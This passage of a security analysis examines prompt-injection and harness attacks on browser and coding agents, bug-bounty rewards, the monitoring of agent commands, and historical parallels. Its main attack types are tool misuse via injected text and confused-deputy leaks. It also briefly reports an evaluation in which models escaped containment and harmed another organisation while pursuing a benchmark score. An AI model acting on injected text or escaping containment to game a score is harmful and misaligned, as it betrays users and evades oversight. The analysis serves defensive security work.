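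An agent with command access may fetch the page as plain text. In that case, the script never runs and the browser's protections don't apply. If the text misleads the model into producing a command, the harness runs it, refuses it, or refers it to the developer or a classifier. In Codex's default setup, the command runs in a sandbox with no network access. In an ordinary Claude Code session, it runs with the developer's own access, which is roughly what XBOW needed three flaws to obtain. A coding agent is still not always easier to attack than a browser, because a current model may ignore the text nearly every time.

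### What Google pays for each kind of attack

Google rewards outside researchers who compromise Chrome or its agent, so its prices offer a rough comparison.

| What the researcher demonstrates | Highest reward | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| A full chain from a web page to code outside Chrome's sandbox | $250,000 | 2026 |
| A controlled write to memory in the browser, graphics or network process | $20,000 | October 2026 |
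| A write to memory in a renderer | $8,000 | October 2026 |
| A breach of the agent's security boundaries | $20,000 | December 2025 |
| A way around site isolation | $30,000 | Early 2025 |

The top reward for a full chain is 12.5 times that for breaching the agent's boundaries. The agent reward remained in place after a general cut to Chrome rewards in spring 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Gangwar's *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (2026) describes a further revision in October and mentions no change to the agent reward.

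These two rewards are for different achievements, however. To qualify for the agent reward, an injection must make the agent take a rogue action without confirmation, send out sensitive data without giving the user a real chance to object, or get past a protection that should have stopped it (The Hacker News, 2025). None of these requires running code on the user's machine.

Site isolation is a better comparison. Parker writes that an attacker who controls an unrestricted agent has "effectively a Site Isolation bypass". The early 2025 version of Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered up to $30,000 for bypassing site isolation by conventional means. Google has since rewritten those rules, and in October it introduced rewards of up to $20,000 for high-impact bugs. If these include site isolation bypasses, the two rewards are now equal. A separate Google programme for products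 such as Gemini and Workspace pays up to $30,000 for prompt injection, unauthorised actions and data theft, according to Android Authority.

Even a fair comparison of rewards would be a poor guide to difficulty. Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, estimates that a full Chrome chain once took a team of four between six and nine months. XBOW's first chain took two months. The one that earned $250,000 took six days and about $40,000 in AI charges, although it built on months of earlier work. Google's highest reward for a sandbox escape was already $250,000 in 2025, so it stayed the same while the work became much faster. Calif earned $117,000 for its five-flaw chain, which ended in the graphics process.

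Google's rewards for vulnerability reports also depend on how many it receives. In spring 2026, after AI tools had produced a surge of reports, Google cut the base reward for a memory error to $500. In October it raised the reward to $2,000, although the harm from memory errors had presumably not quadrupled. Flaws in Google's open-source software also remained just as dangerous that month, but *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) explains that the company temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme because so many automated ones were invalid.

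Under its early 2025 rules, Google also paid much less for attacks that needed the user's help. A sandbox escape that depended on one or two ordinary clicks earned at most $10,000. This makes sense for a browser, where a page that attacks on loading is much more dangerous than one that needs the user to click in the right place. The same principle would undervalue many attacks on agents, because they often begin with a user's request, which is a normal part of using an agent.

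Finally, a company pays for information it can use. Google rewards the first useful report of a flaw, and a panel decides the amount. Google learns little from another injection that misleads the planner, because it designed Chrome on the assumption that this will happen. A low reward for an agent attack may therefore mean that the attack is easy, that the company already expects it, or that the company has no complete fix. The harm may still be large, since an attacker may want the victim's online accounts more than the laptop.

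### Detecting a command that looks like ordinary work

Security software often detects intrusions by monitoring programs for unusual behavior. One common sign is a program unexpectedly starting another program, called a child process. For example, a web server that opens a command interpreter is suspicious because serving pages rarely requires one.

Monitoring for unusual activity works for some agents. The hotel-finding agent in Microsoft's demonstration had no reason to start other programs, so the calculator it opened would have stood out in the host's records. Monitoring works much less well for coding agents, which start interpreters, run installers and contact package registries all day, so installing a malicious package looks much like installing a useful one. For the same reason, ordinary monitoring had little to flag in the agentjacking tests.

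Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, has written that an agent that drifts from its user's intent is "indistinguishable from an insider attack". Forrester applied this comparison to an OpenAI evaluation in which models broke out of their containment and harmed another organisation while pursuing a benchmark score. The models had received no hostile instructions, but to an outside observer their activity would have looked much like a deliberate attack. Monitoring software can therefore flag a harmful action without showing whether an attacker, the user or a model's mistake caused it.

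An attack through an agent is often easier to recognize from a command's effects than from the command itself. Running a project's tests is normal, but it is not normal for a test to start a program that keeps running after the session ends, open a file of SSH keys or contact a server the project has never used. The operating system can record all of these events regardless of how the model interpreted the command. They are easier to spot when the agent's permitted access is narrower. If policy allows connections only to PyPI, any other attempted connection deserves attention.

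A separate account for the agent, like the ones Codex creates on Windows, also helps investigators. When the agent and the developer share an account, system records may not show which of them ran a command.

Agents can also leave evidence that traditional exploits rarely do. Chrome's agent lists each step in a work log that the user can watch, and a harness can save the text the model read and the tool calls that followed. An investigator with a good record may find the attacker's instructions in plain language. The record is only useful if an attacker who controls the agent can't edit it, so the harness should store it where the agent's tools can't reach it.

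Browser agents are the hardest to monitor from the operating system. When Atlas copied text from one site to another, or Hossen's agents approved a stranger's request for access, no new program started and the traffic went to websites as usual. Only the browser, the websites and the agent's own log could have recorded anything unusual.

### Where the cases belong

The three kinds of failure behind the name "agent RCE" resemble different older attacks.

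| Kind | Cases | Closest older attack | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic flaw reached through the model | Semantic Kernel's search filter | Command injection | Correct the code that handles the model's output |
| Tool misuse through prompt injection | NVIDIA's watering hole, Friendly Fire, agentjacking, the Atlas and Comet leaks | Confused deputy | Reduce or separate the agent's access |
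| Harness flaw | AutoJack, ClawJacked, CVE-2025-59536, Plugin4Shell and Gemini CLI's folder flaw | Missing authentication or verification | Correct the harness |

Some cases combine a conventional flaw with tool misuse. Semantic Kernel's download function didn't check the file path, and the attacker reached it by misleading the model into using a tool. The Cline attack probably began with tool misuse and then relied on a cache that the pipeline wrongly shared with the release job. If the attacker did use that route, fixing either problem would have prevented the altered package, and Cline fixed both.

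Cases of the same kind also differ in harm and in how much they require of the victim. Friendly Fire ran a program on the developer's machine, whereas the Atlas and Comet leaks exposed data from websites and were not RCE. Among the harness flaws, ClawJacked needed a weak password and a visit to a malicious page, while Gemini CLI's folder flaw could affect a build pipeline with nobody present.

Pandex's llms.txt experiment belongs with older attacks on software supply chains. It fits none of the three, because nobody had planted hostile text and the agents' harnesses may have had no flaw.

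### Is agent RCE a new category?

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four attacks from about ten days in July 2026 and argues that all four share the same underlying flaw. The first was against Claude for Chrome, which, according to Manifold Security, did not verify that certain requests came from the user. The attack is serious because Claude for Chrome can read the user's email, but the flaw is a missing check in ordinary code, a kind of mistake that programmers have made for decades and can correct without improving the model.

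Much of the evidence supports this more sceptical view. Most agent flaws with CVE numbers fit weakness types that predate language models, and Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988. Someone could have recommended the main repairs to Semantic Kernel, AutoGen Studio and the plugin installers without knowing anything about language models.

The older ideas help less with tool misuse. Hardy's remedy works when the user can name what the task needs, as the Tymshare user named a file. A developer who asks an agent to fix the open errors hasn't named any files or commands. The agent has to work these out partly from the error reports, which strangers can write.

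Injection is an imperfect model too, because a prompt has no equivalent of a database query's placeholders. Fraud against people may be a closer parallel. Parker refers to the "social engineering" of agents, a term security staff normally use for deceiving employees into misusing their access. No patch can make an employee immune to forged invoices, so companies train their staff to be suspicious and also limit what one person can approve alone. Much the same combination makes sense for agents. The parallel fails at scale, because one piece of text may mislead thousands of copies of the same model, whereas a swindler has to persuade each employee separately. But a harness can check every action before it happens, which no employer could do with its staff.

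The coding mistakes are therefore mostly old. The new element is a widely used program that takes instructions in ordinary language from several sources and carries them out with a person's privileges. This deserves its own entry in a company's threat model, the list of attacks it plans for, even if the CVE system needs no new category for it. A team that treats agent attacks as wholly new may neglect authentication and input checks that would have stopped several of them. Treating them as ordinary injection carries a different risk, because the team may wait for a patch that never comes.

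### Windows 95 and the early web

Second Thoughts' 2025 essay *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* instead compares AI agents to Windows 95, on which practically any program could change any data on the computer. Developers relied on this access, and removing it would have broken thousands of applications. Microsoft and antivirus companies therefore blocked individual techniques, and virus writers found others. When antivirus programs began checking whether files had grown, for example, the Chernobyl virus hid in unused gaps within them. It infected an estimated 60 million computers. Microsoft didn't solve the underlying problem until the 2000s, when it moved users to a different operating system, Windows NT.

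The resemblance to agents is strong in two respects. Broad access makes agents both useful and dangerous, and developers who rely on filters alone will have to keep responding to new attacks. The essay was also right that the lack of known attacks would not last. Viruses took 10 to 15 years to become a serious problem for personal computers, but someone published the altered version of Cline in February 2026, only months after the essay appeared.

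Second Thoughts points out that computer scientists already knew how to build a secure operating system in 1995, and Microsoft's difficulty was getting everyone to move to one. By contrast, nobody knows how to build a model that reliably separates instructions from data, so developers have no equivalent of Windows NT to move to.

But this overstates the problem, because most agents already run on descendants of Windows NT or on other systems with separate accounts and enforced permissions. Running an agent in a sandbox provides the protection that Windows 95 lacked. CaMeL also shows that a design can be secure for some office tasks even if its model is not. The objection in the essay's footnote is that such designs either restrict what agents can do or leave some attacks possible. That is true, but Windows NT also restricted what programs could do.

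The early web is a more encouraging precedent. Browsers became much safer because their developers limited what any script could reach, which did not require recognising every malicious script. They introduced these limits gradually, as existing websites already depended on looser rules. Chrome's developers are taking a similar approach with its agent, and Google's *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* describes how they are adjusting the agent's defences in response to how people use it.

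A browser can sandbox its renderer with little loss to the user, however, because the renderer can do nearly all its work without access to the user's files. An agent needs access to files or other resources outside its sandbox to be useful.

Ordinary browsing is also still becoming safer. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) explains that Chrome's developers now use AI to find, sort and patch flaws and to deliver updates faster. XBOW's six-day chain shows that attackers can use AI to find flaws too, but each flaw Google fixes is gone from every updated browser. The same methods can remove coding mistakes from an agent's harness, but the agent will still need to read strangers' text and act for its user in the same session.
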